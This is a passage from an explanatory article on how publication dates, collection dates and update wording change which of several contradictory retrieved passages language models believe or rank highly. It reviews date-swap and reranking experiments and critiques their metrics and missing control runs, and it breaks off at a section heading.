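# How publication dates and update wording affect which retrieved passages language models believe

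## Publication dates, update wording and the time at which a claim holds

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents or the web, and a language model then answers a question from the texts that the search returned. Developers use it because a model learns nothing new after its training ends, while officeholders, prices and rules keep changing. Any collection that grows over the years comes to hold contradictions. For example, a search may return an old page with one minister's name and a newer page with another's. A date on a page, or a phrase such as "as of this year", gives the model an easy and often good way to choose between them, but the date on a page may not match the period during which its claim is true.

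### From question to answer

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a fairly typical retrieval system for *HoH*, their benchmark of questions whose answers changed on Wikipedia. A search engine returns the 20 documents that best match the question. Software cuts them into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), with 32 tokens of overlap between neighbours. An embedding model then turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar, and the system picks the passages closest to the question. Many systems then use another model, called a reranker, to reorder these passages. The top five go to the reader, the language model that writes the answer.

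Matching by meaning takes almost no account of time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy document that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The question is about equally similar to both versions, so the search step cannot distinguish them. Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect on a collection built to include old and current versions of the same articles. Ordinary keyword search put a document with the correct answer among the top five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%, so both appeared for at least three-quarters of the questions.

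### Three times that can all differ

The publication date is the date that a passage or page carries, whether or not that date is accurate. The question date is the date for which someone wants the answer, usually today. The validity interval is the period during which a claim is correct. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026), a system that stores single facts together with their validity intervals, represents each interval as [t_s, t_e), where the claim becomes true at t_s and stops being true at t_e. A claim answers a question about time t correctly if t_s ≤ t < t_e, whatever the publication date.

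An invented case shows how far the three can drift apart. In October 2026 someone asks who directs a certain museum, and the search returns these passages:

| Passage | Publication date | Claim | Validity interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine profile | March 2021 | Ines Duarte is the director | January 2019 to June 2024 |
| Press notice | May 2024 | Tomas Lind is director from 1 July 2024 | July 2024 onwards |
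| Reprint of the profile | September 2026 | Ines Duarte is the director | January 2019 to June 2024 |

Only the press notice leads to the right answer. It is neither the newest passage nor the oldest, and it was published before its claim came true. The reprint is an old text under a new date, so a reader that trusts the newest passage will name a director who left more than two years ago. If the question is instead who directed the museum in 2022, the profile and the reprint become right and the press notice no longer helps, even though the passages are unchanged.

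In real collections, too, a document's publication date can differ from the time at which its claims hold. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that a document from 2023 may discuss events of 2020, while one from 2018 may contain a fact that stays true until 2022. Their system still needs publication dates, however. When a sentence gives no explicit start date, the system uses the document's date as t_s and flags the interval as inferred.

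A passage sometimes has a fourth date, the collection date, which is the day a system fetched its copy of the page. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) study this date in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*. In one of their examples, a Wikipedia revision from August 2024 lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from July 2025 lists him with the Boston Bruins. If a crawler fetched the current page yesterday and an old mirror of it today, the older text would have the later collection date, because fetching a page doesn't update its contents.

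### A changed world or a corrected record

A newer passage can contradict an older one because the world changed, in which case each passage was right in its own time. In the June 2024 snapshot of Wikipedia, Ouyang and colleagues found Lord de Mauley listed as the current Master of the Horse, an office in the British royal household, and in the July snapshot they found Lord Ashton of Hyde. A contradiction can also come from a correction, as when a film database credits the wrong cinematographer and an editor puts in the right name years later. The older passage was then never right, so its validity interval is empty.

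Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, used "update" for bringing a store of knowledge into line with a changed world, as when Joe's salary goes up by 5%. They used "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same. They argued that no single set of rules can govern the two. Everyday English uses "update" for both, so "change" and "correction" are less ambiguous.

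The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* uses an example to show why the time a claim describes matters. A woman knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells her that there is a book, she can conclude that there is no magazine. If she hears instead that someone has put a book on the table since she got her first information, she can conclude nothing about the magazine, which may be lying beside the book. Adding times to the claims makes the difference clear. She starts with the belief that exactly one of the two items is on the table at time t₁. Learning that a book is there at t₁ rules out a magazine at t₁, but learning that a book is there at a later time t₂ does not. The sentence "there is a book on the table" can therefore support different conclusions depending on the time it describes. A retrieved passage's publication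 date suggests that time but doesn't establish it.

Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, showed that belief revision and belief update can both follow from one general rule of conditioning, and that they differ mainly in what the agent believes at the start. Revision assumes that the facts in question do not change. A reader with two contradictory passages therefore needs some prior idea of which facts can change, which dates alone do not supply.

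Facts that cannot change, such as who directed a film released in 1974, make a clean test of recency preference, the tendency to favour the passage with the newer date. If a passage from 2012 and a passage from 2025 give different names, at least one of them was wrong when it appeared, and the words "as of 2025" add nothing to the claim. The later date may still deserve a little weight, because corrections come after the errors they correct. But new errors, such as a copying slip or confusion with a remake, also come after correct statements, so the date is at best weak evidence about which writer was more careful. If the passages disagree about who holds an office, however, a later date is a reason to think that the earlier claim has expired. A model with the same recency preference in both cases is applying a habit that is sensible for office-holders to a question where most of its justification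 is missing.

Benchmarks built from Wikipedia's history tend to blur the distinction between a change in the world and an editor's correction. Ouyang and colleagues compare monthly snapshots, filter out changes of spelling and pronouns, and label the earlier answer "outdated" whenever the remaining difference is factual. Their filters do not separate the two kinds of change. In one of their examples, the median income in the New Zealand region of Otago goes from $30,000 to $39,100 between the October and November 2024 snapshots. Incomes do not rise by 30% in a month, so an editor most likely replaced one survey's figure with a later one's. Zerhoudi and colleagues use revision histories in a similar way, ending a claim's interval when the sentence disappears from the page, and they warn that editorial corrections can be mistaken for real changes. A high score on such data means agreement with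 the latest revision. Oh and colleagues went further and checked team changes, such as Harris's move to Boston, against official transaction notices.

Some contradictions fit both descriptions. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a search that returns a 2015 guideline with a drug dose of 50 mg and a 2026 guideline with a dose of 100 mg. The revision may be genuine or fabricated, or the evidence may be too thin to tell. If it is genuine, which description fits depends on the question. The recommended dose changed in 2026, but the dose that works best in patients probably did not, so on that second question the 2026 guideline is a correction.

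### How a date reaches the reader

The simplest way to show a model a passage's date is to add a line of metadata. Ouyang and colleagues' prompt puts a "Last Modified Time" beside each document's title, gives today's date at the top, and includes an instruction to give an answer that is up to date as of today. *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for rerankers, appends a timestamp to the text of each passage and keeps a separate timestamp for the query. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) puts "Published on:" and a date before the passage. These labels mean different things. A recent "last modified" date may reflect only a trivial edit, such as a changed comma, and whoever runs the page usually controls the date.

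A date can also appear in the text itself, as part of update wording. This wording consists of phrases, such as "as of", "no longer" and "has since taken over from", that present a claim as replacing an earlier one. For example, the Wikipedia page on Jamaica's football team has a note that its player statistics are correct as of 30 June 2024. Such a phrase stays with the sentence when someone copies it elsewhere, whereas a metadata line is easily lost. Researchers who want to study the date on its own therefore have to exclude this wording. The quality check in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rejects any historical document with an explicit label such as "archived", "outdated" or "superseded".

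Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that the models of that time relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features such as scientific references or a neutral tone. It is therefore not obvious that wording should matter much, but update wording differs from these features because it makes a claim about time.

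Many systems strip metadata before passing text to the model, so the model often sees no date. Splitting a page into passages can also remove the date, because the dateline at the top stays with the first passage unless the software copies it to the others. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that systems that store single facts generally keep them as plain text or embeddings, with no record of when each fact is valid. Oh and colleagues cite two web-crawling tools that do return dates, Diffbot (the time of the crawl) and Firecrawl (the time of the previous crawl), but add that this does not establish how often such fields reach a model's input.

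### Why search engines reward fresh pages

Dates influence answers before a language model reads any passage, because web search has favoured new pages since long before language models used it. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, traces the idea that a "query deserves freshness" to a 2007 interview with Amit Singhal, then an engineer at Google. Google's *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011) explained the reasoning with the query "olympics". Someone who types that word probably wants the 2012 Games rather than those of 1900. According to the Los Angeles Times (2011), the new ranking affected roughly 35% of searches and aimed at recent events, regularly recurring events and frequently updated subjects. Google said in a follow-up post (2011) that the change was noticeable in around 6–10% of searches.

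Google designed this preference to be selective. Its *How results are automatically generated* explains that the weight of each ranking factor varies with the query, and gives freshness as its example. A blanket discount for age is less selective and can also push correct documents out of the top results. When Ouyang and colleagues added one to their search engine, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a correct document also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%.

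### Two meanings of "recency bias"

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* uses "recency bias" to mean a preference for newer dates. Elsewhere the phrase often means a preference for text near the end of the model's input, whatever its date. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses "recency" in that positional sense and "primacy" for a preference for the beginning. Some models favour the beginning and others the end, and models tend to favour the end when inputs are longer.

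Sorting passages by date mixes the effect of date with the effect of position. Ouyang and colleagues gave models one correct and one outdated passage, both with dates, and changed only the order. They gave one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for "unsure", scaled so that 100 is perfect. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.9 with the newer passage first and 61.0 with it last. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the newer passage last, rising from 7.8 to 61.5, as did GPT-4o, which rose from 58.0 to 71.4 on a smaller sample. An experimenter who always put the newer passage last would have greatly overestimated Qwen's use of dates. All three models date from 2024, so the size of these effects may differ in current models.

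*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* also cites evidence that position matters only marginally in practical RAG, where misleading passages can appear at either end of the input. This is compatible with the large swings above, since position effects that cancel out over many ordinary searches need not cancel when two passages are compared directly. Oh and colleagues control for position by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

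## What happens to an answer when two passages swap dates

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a date by swapping the publication dates of two contradictory passages and leaving their text unchanged. Chiang and Lee (2024) appear to have run the first such controlled test in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*. They gave language models a yes/no question and two web pages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". A line under each page's title gave its publication date, 1 April 2020 for one page and 1 April 2024 for the other. They then swapped the dates and asked again.

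Chiang and Lee took 355 of their questions from ConflictingQA, a collection of real controversies that Wan and colleagues built for their study of convincing evidence. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions such as "Are electric cars really green?". They turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and kept up to 20 results for each. Two language models labelled every page as supporting "yes" or "no", and a page was kept only if they agreed. The passages were extracts of 512 tokens without a web address or publication date, so Chiang and Lee could attach their own dates.

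The other 125 questions concern things that do not exist. One asks whether the "PantheraX genome project" has successfully edited leopard genes to prevent a genetic disease. GPT-4 wrote these questions and then a page of roughly 500 words for each side. It was told to include convincing technical detail but no specific dates, so that nothing in the text would clash with the date line. GPT-4 also checked that each page supported the intended side, and one of the two researchers confirmed by hand that the entities were fictional.

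Chiang and Lee tested ten models, but they used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus only in a separate test with screenshots of web pages. They ran the date test on invented entities with the other eight models, and on real controversies with only six because their budget did not cover the Claude models. Each model answered once with a single "yes" or "no" and once step by step with a short explanation. To cancel out position effects, they ran every question with the passages in both orders and accepted an answer only if it was the same both times.

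### Flip ratio, "no" share and the McNemar test

The flip ratio is the share of questions whose answer changes when the two passages swap dates. The "no" share is the share of questions a model answers "no" under one assignment of dates. If a model favours newer passages, its "no" share should be higher when the passage supporting "no" is dated 2024 than when it is dated 2020.

A high flip ratio does not prove such a preference. A model that chose "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability, would change half of its answers even if it ignored the dates. For example, when Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answered step by step without being told today's date, its flip ratio was 73.6%, but its "no" share was 21.6% under both date assignments. The swap changed as many answers to "no" as away from it.

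Much of this instability probably has nothing to do with dates. Chiang and Lee generated the step-by-step answers at a temperature of 1.0, so the same input could produce different answers on different runs. In another test, they swapped web addresses so that the pages seemed to come from Wikipedia and WordPress. Llama 3 8B changed 70.4% of its step-by-step answers after this swap, even though the swap had no significant effect on any model in that mode. The 73.6% flip ratio for the date swap is only slightly higher.

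The flip ratio also mixes several kinds of change. A step-by-step answer can be "inconclusive", and an answer that depends on passage order counts as a separate category. For Llama 3 8B, a "no" share of 21.6% is 27 of the 125 questions, so at most 54 questions can have moved to or from "no". Since 92 changed, at least 38 moved between the other categories.

The McNemar test checks whether swapping the dates shifts answers more often in one direction than the other. Let b be the number of questions that a model answers with "no" only when the no-passage is newer, and c the number that it answers with "no" only when the no-passage is older. If the dates had no systematic effect, b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). A value above about 6.6 meets Chiang and Lee's threshold, a probability below 1% that chance alone would produce an imbalance this large.

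Their figures for GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, illustrate the test. When it wasn't given today's date, the model directly answered "no" to 95 questions if the passage supporting "no" was newer and to 53 if it was older, so b − c is 42. Only 59 answers changed in any way, so b + c is at most 59 and the statistic is at least 29.9. For Llama 3 8B in the example above, b equals c, so the statistic is zero however many answers changed.

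### Direct answers about invented entities

The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were "no". Chiang and Lee added the sentence "Today is 2024/04/30." to the prompt in half of the runs.

| Model | Today's date not stated: no-passage newer | Today's date not stated: no-passage older | Today's date stated: no-passage newer | Today's date stated: no-passage older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
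| GPT-4-turbo | 76.0% | 42.4% | 92.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.0% | 73.6% | 99.2% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.8% | 84.8% | 99.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6% | 76.0% | 99.2% | 32.8% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 48.0% | 44.8% | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.2% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4-turbo followed the newer passage even when the prompt didn't include today's date. Adding the date widened the gap between its two "no" shares from 33.6 to 72.8 points. Claude 3 Sonnet and the two Llama 3 models had gaps of 10 to 14 points without the date and 45 to 73 points with it. Swapping the passages' dates clearly changed Claude 3 Haiku's answers only when the prompt included today's date.

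Swapping the dates hardly changed the Llama 2 models' answers, but this may not mean that dates had no influence. The smaller model never gave a consistent "no", and the larger one almost always did. When a model favors one word this strongly, the effect of any feature of the passages is hard to detect.

For GPT-4-turbo, the date mattered much more than the apparent source. Its share of "no" answers was 83.2% when the passage supporting "no" had a Wikipedia address and 74.4% when it had a WordPress address, a gap of 8.8 points. Yet the models named Wikipedia as the more trustworthy source when Chiang and Lee asked them. Later models may weigh sources more heavily. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between passages and found that they ranked sources by credibility consistently, although repeating a claim from a less credible source could overturn that ranking.

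### Why today's date makes a difference

The large effect of stating today's date is a little odd, because the 2024 page is newer than the 2020 page whatever day it is. Today's date does show that the 2020 page is four years old and the 2024 page only four weeks old. It may also make clear that the question is about the present, or draw attention to dates. Without today's date, a model may treat April 2024 with caution because its training data ended before then. Chiang and Lee's design does not separate these explanations.

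They also could not be sure that the commercial models lacked the date in the other runs, since a provider may add it to the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's text. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received the date even when the researchers left the system prompt empty. Over one week, its accuracy on questions unrelated to time varied by up to 4 points on one benchmark. An effect of that size is too small to explain the 39-point growth in GPT-4-turbo's gap. Both halves of a date swap would also normally contain the same hidden date, so it could change the size of the preference but would not create one by itself.

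Where the date appears can also matter. *ViAdminShift* (2026) asks models about Vietnam's local administrative units, which a reform redrew in 2025, without giving them any passages. With reasoning off and the current date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 recent models gave only the old unit in 68–100% of their answers. Putting the date in the question worked better, though most models still gave many outdated answers. Whether placement has the same effect when two dated passages conflict is an open question.

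A model can give an outdated answer even with search results and today's date in its prompt. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes a deployed search assistant that was given the date, 8 August 2026, and still confirmed Alex Chriss as head of PayPal, more than five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had run one search and opened none of the results. In a controlled test on sports facts, the open model Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the right page among search results, and none when the researchers put the same page directly into the prompt. Some outdated answers therefore come from not reading the evidence. Swapping the dates on two passages already in the prompt does not measure this kind of error.

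### Step-by-step answers

When the models explained their reasoning but did not have today's date, swapping the dates noticeably changed how often only two of the eight answered "no". GPT-4-turbo answered "no" 20.0% of the time when the passage supporting that answer was newer and 4.8% when it was older. For Llama 3 70B, the shares were 36.0% and 23.2%. The other six models' shares changed by less than 2 points. With today's date in the prompt, the swap had a significant effect on all eight. Making the "no" passage the older one lowered Llama 3 70B's share from 68.0% to 15.2% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 59.2% to 24.0%. Even the Llama 2 models' shares changed, by 11.2 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger.

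Reasoning step by step did not consistently strengthen or weaken the preference. With today's date, GPT-4-turbo's gap was 25.6 points, compared with 72.8 for its direct answers, while the gaps for Haiku and Llama 3 70B grew. These comparisons are somewhat misleading because step-by-step answers can also be inconclusive. A model that often gives inconclusive answers gives fewer "no" answers to begin with, so that number can't fall as far. Chiang and Lee suggest that an inconclusive answer may be the right response to contradictory evidence.

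With today's date, the "no" share misses most of the changes in Claude 3 Sonnet's answers. The share was 17.6% when the no-passage was newer and zero when that passage was older. This difference accounts for 22 questions, but 91 of the 125 answers changed. The other 69 moved between "yes", "inconclusive" and answers that depended on the order. In some of these, a newer yes-passage may have changed an inconclusive or order-dependent answer to "yes", which would also be a recency preference. Chiang and Lee's McNemar test cannot detect this because it treats all answers other than "no" as the same.

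The explanations give some direct evidence that the models used the dates. Chiang and Lee searched them for "2020" and "2024" and found a mention in 32.8% of Llama 3 8B's responses and 93.6% of GPT-4-turbo's. The models often wrote that they were relying on the more up-to-date source. Chiang and Lee also trained Tulu 2 on about 1,270 pairs of answers by Llama 3 8B, teaching it to favour answers written with dates or sources in view over those written without them. Afterwards, Tulu 2 mentioned dates and sources more often, and its answers depended on them more.

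### Real controversies and invented entities

The effect was much smaller on ConflictingQA's real questions. The next table compares the two sets for the six models that were tested on both, with today's date in the prompt. Each figure is the share of "no" answers when the passage supporting "no" was newer minus the share when it was older, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct, invented entities | Direct, real controversies | Step by step, invented entities | Step by step, real controversies |
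|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.8 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.8 | 17.5 | 52.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4 | 14.4 | 31.2 | 4.8 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 12.0 | 0.2 | 12.8 | −1.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.2 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

Chiang and Lee's explanation is that the models already leaned towards particular answers to the real questions. Their training data included many texts about topics such as antidepressants and nuclear power, and an instruction to use only the passages does not necessarily stop a model from using that knowledge. If it already leans towards "yes", a later date on the no-passage is less likely to change its answer. The models learned nothing about PantheraX in training, so their answers must depend on the passages and their dates. *Whose Facts Win?* uses made-up conflicts for the same reason.

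The two sets also differ in ways other than prior knowledge. GPT-4 wrote both invented pages to the same instructions, so they are about equally long, detailed and relevant, while real pages vary a lot. Wan and colleagues found that opening a page with a sentence stating which question it was about made models side with it noticeably more often. A date is less likely to change the answer when one passage is plainly more relevant than the other. Real pages may also mention years and events that do not fit the date attached to them. And for some of Wan and colleagues' questions, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, a later date is a poor reason to change one's mind.

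The results on invented entities are therefore best read as showing how much a date can matter when little else separates two passages. The results on real controversies are probably closer to what happened in ordinary searches with models of that time. Searches about obscure products or very recent events may be closer to the invented case, since a model's training data contains little about them.

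### Preference is not error

Questions about PantheraX have no correct answer, and the controversies in ConflictingQA have no agreed answer, so Chiang and Lee's test measures preference. They leave open whether that preference is desirable. A person who knew nothing about a subject except what they had read on two equally detailed pages, published four years apart, could sensibly guess that the newer one was right.

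How sensible it is for a model to change its answer when two passages swap dates depends on whether the fact in question can change. A page from 2020 could truthfully report that the PantheraX project had not yet succeeded, and a page from 2024 that it had. If the dates were swapped, the pages could not both be right, because a project that had succeeded by 2020 would still have succeeded by 2024. Other invented questions, such as whether a dental implant called "DentaHeal 400" can regenerate tooth enamel, concern facts that do not normally change. Chiang and Lee report only totals for all 125 questions, so it is unclear whether any model treated the two kinds of question differently.

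They also tested only one pair of dates. With today's date in the prompt, the 2024 page was both the newer page and the one closer to the question date, so a preference for either would look the same. Asking what was true in early 2021 would separate the two, because the 2020 page would then be closer. Finding out whether a preference causes mistakes also requires questions with known answers, like those in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), where some of the misleading pages are newer than the correct one.

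### Date swaps on models from 2025 and 2026

Few studies have tested date swaps on newer models, and no one seems to have directly repeated Chiang and Lee's experiment on current reasoning models. The closest studies also change either the task or the kind of date.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used models as judges that pick the better of two answers to a question. One answer was labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then the labels were swapped. On explanations of factual subjects, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices towards the answer with the newer label by 30 points, and those of Qwen3 235B, a 2025 model, by 32 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had found the same 30-point shift for GPT-4o. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points when it judged creative writing, where a date is almost no evidence of quality.

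Most of these judges never mentioned the date in their reasons, unlike GPT-4-turbo in Chiang and Lee's test, so a user who read only the explanations would have missed the effect. But judging finished answers is a different task from answering from retrieved passages, and a 75-year difference is extreme. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* tested a task closer to retrieval and found that a date tag can flip a model's judgement of which of two passages is more relevant.

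Oh and colleagues tested models up to September 2026 on questions with reference answers, so their results measure error. They swapped the collection dates of two revisions of a page while keeping the texts and their true revision dates visible. For a question about 10 January, for example, they listed the newer revision as collected on 10 January and the older one on 11 January, or the reverse. When the older revision had the question's date, the accuracy of five open-weight models on 595 Wikipedia pages fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 72B dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%, mostly because it gave the outdated answer. Telling the models explicitly not to choose by collection date barely helped.

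These models seem to favour dates that match the question, or lie very near it, more than late dates as such, so this powerful effect is not a recency preference. In the example, the models followed the older text when it had the earlier of the two collection dates, because that date matched the question. Oh and colleagues then replaced 11 January with 9 January, which made the matching date the later one, and accuracy still fell by 29 to 40 points. Swapping dates that lay months after the question lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. In a separate comparison, dates labelled as publication dates also changed answers, as did administrative dates that the prompt described as irrelevant.

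As in Chiang and Lee's results, the effect grew when the entities were fictional. On 128 invented records, such as a company whose headquarters moves from one city to another, the same swap lowered the five models' accuracy by 92 to 96 points. Unlike the PantheraX questions, these records have a right answer, because the researchers specified what changed and when. They caution that the records are very short and lack the historical hints a Wikipedia page may contain, which could explain part of the difference.

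Reasoning reduced the errors in one model but did not reliably prevent them. Qwen3.5 35B lost 30.1 points from the swap without its thinking mode and 11.1 points with it. Of two other reasoning models, Ministral 3 14B lost 13.1 points and Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the same Wikipedia pages, too little to distinguish from no effect. On the invented records, both were right every time under either date assignment at high reasoning effort. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, mainly because its longer answers failed the exact-match scoring, though nearly all of them still contained the correct answer.

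These are the best results so far for recent commercial models, but the reason for their robustness is unclear. Neither model can run with reasoning fully off, so the robustness may come from reasoning or from other differences between these models and the open-weight ones. The prompts also showed each text's true revision date, which gave the models a sound basis for choosing between the texts. A web page with a false publication date usually doesn't show the true date as well, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have not been tested on pairs of such pages.

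## How dates move passages in rankings and citations

A date swap shows how a reader treats passages it already has. Dates can also influence which passages a reranker keeps before the reader sees them, and which sources a search assistant then cites. The main experiment on reranking is *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, in which seven models from 2023 and 2024 sorted passages with invented dates.

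### A hundred passages and a hundred invented dates

The researchers used 129 search queries from two public test collections, DL21 and DL22. For each query, BM25, a standard formula for matching keywords, supplied 100 passages, and each model reranked them by relevance. The models sorted ten passages at a time, because long lists quickly fill a prompt. In this method, the group being sorted, called a window, usually starts at the bottom of the list and moves up. Each window overlaps the one before, so a good passage can keep climbing the list.

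The same model then reranked its list again, this time with a publication date in front of each passage. The passage at rank 100 was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below it, back to 1926 at rank 1. The prompt's only criterion was still relevance. A model that treated newer dates as a sign of relevance would therefore move passages up from the bottom, contradicting its earlier ranking.

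The study measures this movement in ranks and in years. Let r be a passage's rank before the researchers added the dates, r′ its rank afterwards, and N the number of passages:

mean absolute rank shift = (1/N) × Σ |r′ − r|

largest absolute rank shift = max |r′ − r|

For the top K places, let y_i be the invented year at rank i before the second run, and y′_i the year at rank i after it:

year shift = (1/K) × Σ (y′_i − y_i), for i from 1 to K

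Suppose five passages dated 2021 to 2025 are ranked from oldest to newest, and the last one moves to second place. The order becomes 2021, 2025, 2022, 2023, 2024. One passage has moved three places and three have moved one place each, so the mean absolute shift is 6/5 = 1.2 and the largest is 3. The average year of the top two rises from 2021.5 to 2023, a year shift of 1.5. The researchers also use Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs still in the same order minus the number now reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Here 3 of the 10 pairs are reversed, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, compared with 1 for an unchanged list.

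The table shows the averages over all queries in each collection.

| Model | Mean absolute rank shift, DL21 | Mean absolute rank shift, DL22 | Year shift in top ten, DL21 | Year shift in top ten, DL22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.58 | 3.75 | 3.24 | 2.97 |
| GPT-4 | 2.07 | 2.31 | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.00 | 5.28 | 3.91 | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.61 | 2.42 | 2.80 | 2.18 |
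| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.54 | 3.69 | 2.05 | 2.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.92 | 2.27 | 0.82 | 1.46 |

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B changed their rankings least, and Llama 3 8B changed its most. The largest move by a single passage was between 61 and 95 places, depending on the model and collection, but this is the most extreme case among thousands of passages and so is weak evidence of how far passages move in an ordinary list. The shift toward newer passages also shrinks quickly further down the ranking. Llama 3 8B made the top fifty only 1.0 to 1.3 years newer.

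A shift of 4.78 years is small relative to the century that the invented dates span. The top ten becomes 4.8 years newer if just one passage climbs into it from rank 58 and pushes out the passage at rank 10. The researchers expected a nearly reversed list if dates had an overwhelming influence, but sliding windows would prevent this in a single run. If windows of ten move up five places at a time, a model that sorted purely by date would carry the five newest passages to the top and leave most others near their old ranks. The top ten would then be 45 years newer, about nine times the largest shift in the table.

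### Any disturbance makes the top newer

A positive year shift in the top ten doesn't show that a model favours newer passages, although the researchers treat any such shift as a sign that it does. The top ten start with the ten oldest dates, 1926 to 1935, so any passage that enters is newer than any it could replace. The year shift is therefore zero if the same ten passages stay and positive if they do not, whatever the reason. In the example with five passages, the model might have moved the last passage up on a second reading because it answers the question, and all the figures would be the same.

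The mean absolute rank shift has a similar problem. Absolute values cannot be negative, so their mean is above zero if even one passage moves. The study's significance test compares this mean with zero, so a significant result shows only that the lists changed.

The pattern over the whole list is weak evidence too, because random shuffling would produce a similar one. The researchers divided each list into groups of ten and found that the upper groups generally became newer and the lower ones older, with little change near the middle, which they compare to a seesaw. For Llama 3 8B on DL22, the average year shifted by +4.8 years in the top group, almost zero at ranks 41 to 50, and −2.0 years in the last group. A completely random shuffle would give every group an expected average year of 1975.5, so the top group would become 45 years newer, the next 35 years newer, and so on down to 45 years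 older at the bottom. A milder disturbance would produce smaller shifts in the same directions.

The researchers also point out that ranks 11 to 20 could have moved in either direction, yet became newer for every model. This point is fair but not conclusive, because 80 passages rank below that group and only ten rank above it. Any passage that moves into the group from far away therefore comes from below and has a newer date.

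### What a second run does without dates

It is unknown how much the lists would have changed without dates. The models sorted the BM25 order in the first run and their own ranking in the second, so the windows contained different sets of passages. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) found that with sliding windows, many relevant passages stay near where they started because they move up only within the current window or the next one. A second run gives these passages another chance to rise.

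Rerankers of this kind are also sensitive to the order of their input. In *ListT5* (2024), shuffling the BM25 order lowered the NDCG@10 of a reranker based on GPT-3.5 by 8.8 points. This score is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. In *ResRank* (2026), reversing the input order lowered a newer system's score by more than 6 points on average. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes two common remedies: combining the results of several input orders, which needs repeated model calls, and training the model to give the same ranking for each order, which leaves the order visible to the model.

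*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of instability when GPT-4o ranked brands and businesses from search snippets. Shuffling the snippets without changing any dates moved well-known names by an average of 2.30 places and niche ones by 4.15. Telling the model to use only the snippets reduced these averages to 1.52 and 0.46. However, none of these results can serve as the missing baseline, because a full shuffle is a bigger disturbance than returning a model's own ranking to it.

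*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* has no control run of any kind. Several would have been possible with the same lists:

- **No dates, or the same date on every passage.** An undated second run would show how much the order changes on a second reading. A run with equal dates would add the effect of putting extra text in front of each passage.
- **Random dates.** If a model ignored the dates, the top ten would be as likely to become older as newer. A shift that was positive on average over many queries would then be real evidence of a recency preference.
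- **Reversed dates, with the newest at rank 1.** A recency preference would now help to hold the existing order in place. If the lists moved much less than in the original test, the direction of the dates would explain the difference.

Among each company's models, the larger or more capable ones changed their rankings less, and the researchers conclude that these models resist recency bias better. But they may rank more consistently with or without dates, so the comparison between models also needs a baseline.

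The study doesn't report whether adding dates made the rankings worse. Human assessors had already judged passages for these queries, so the researchers could have calculated NDCG@10 with and without the dates. Without those scores, the harm is hard to judge, because it depends on which passages move. In a system that sends the top five passages to a language model, swapping two equally good passages at ranks 8 and 12 makes no difference, but if the only passage with the right answer falls from rank 5 to rank 6, the model never receives it.

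### Pairs of equally relevant passages

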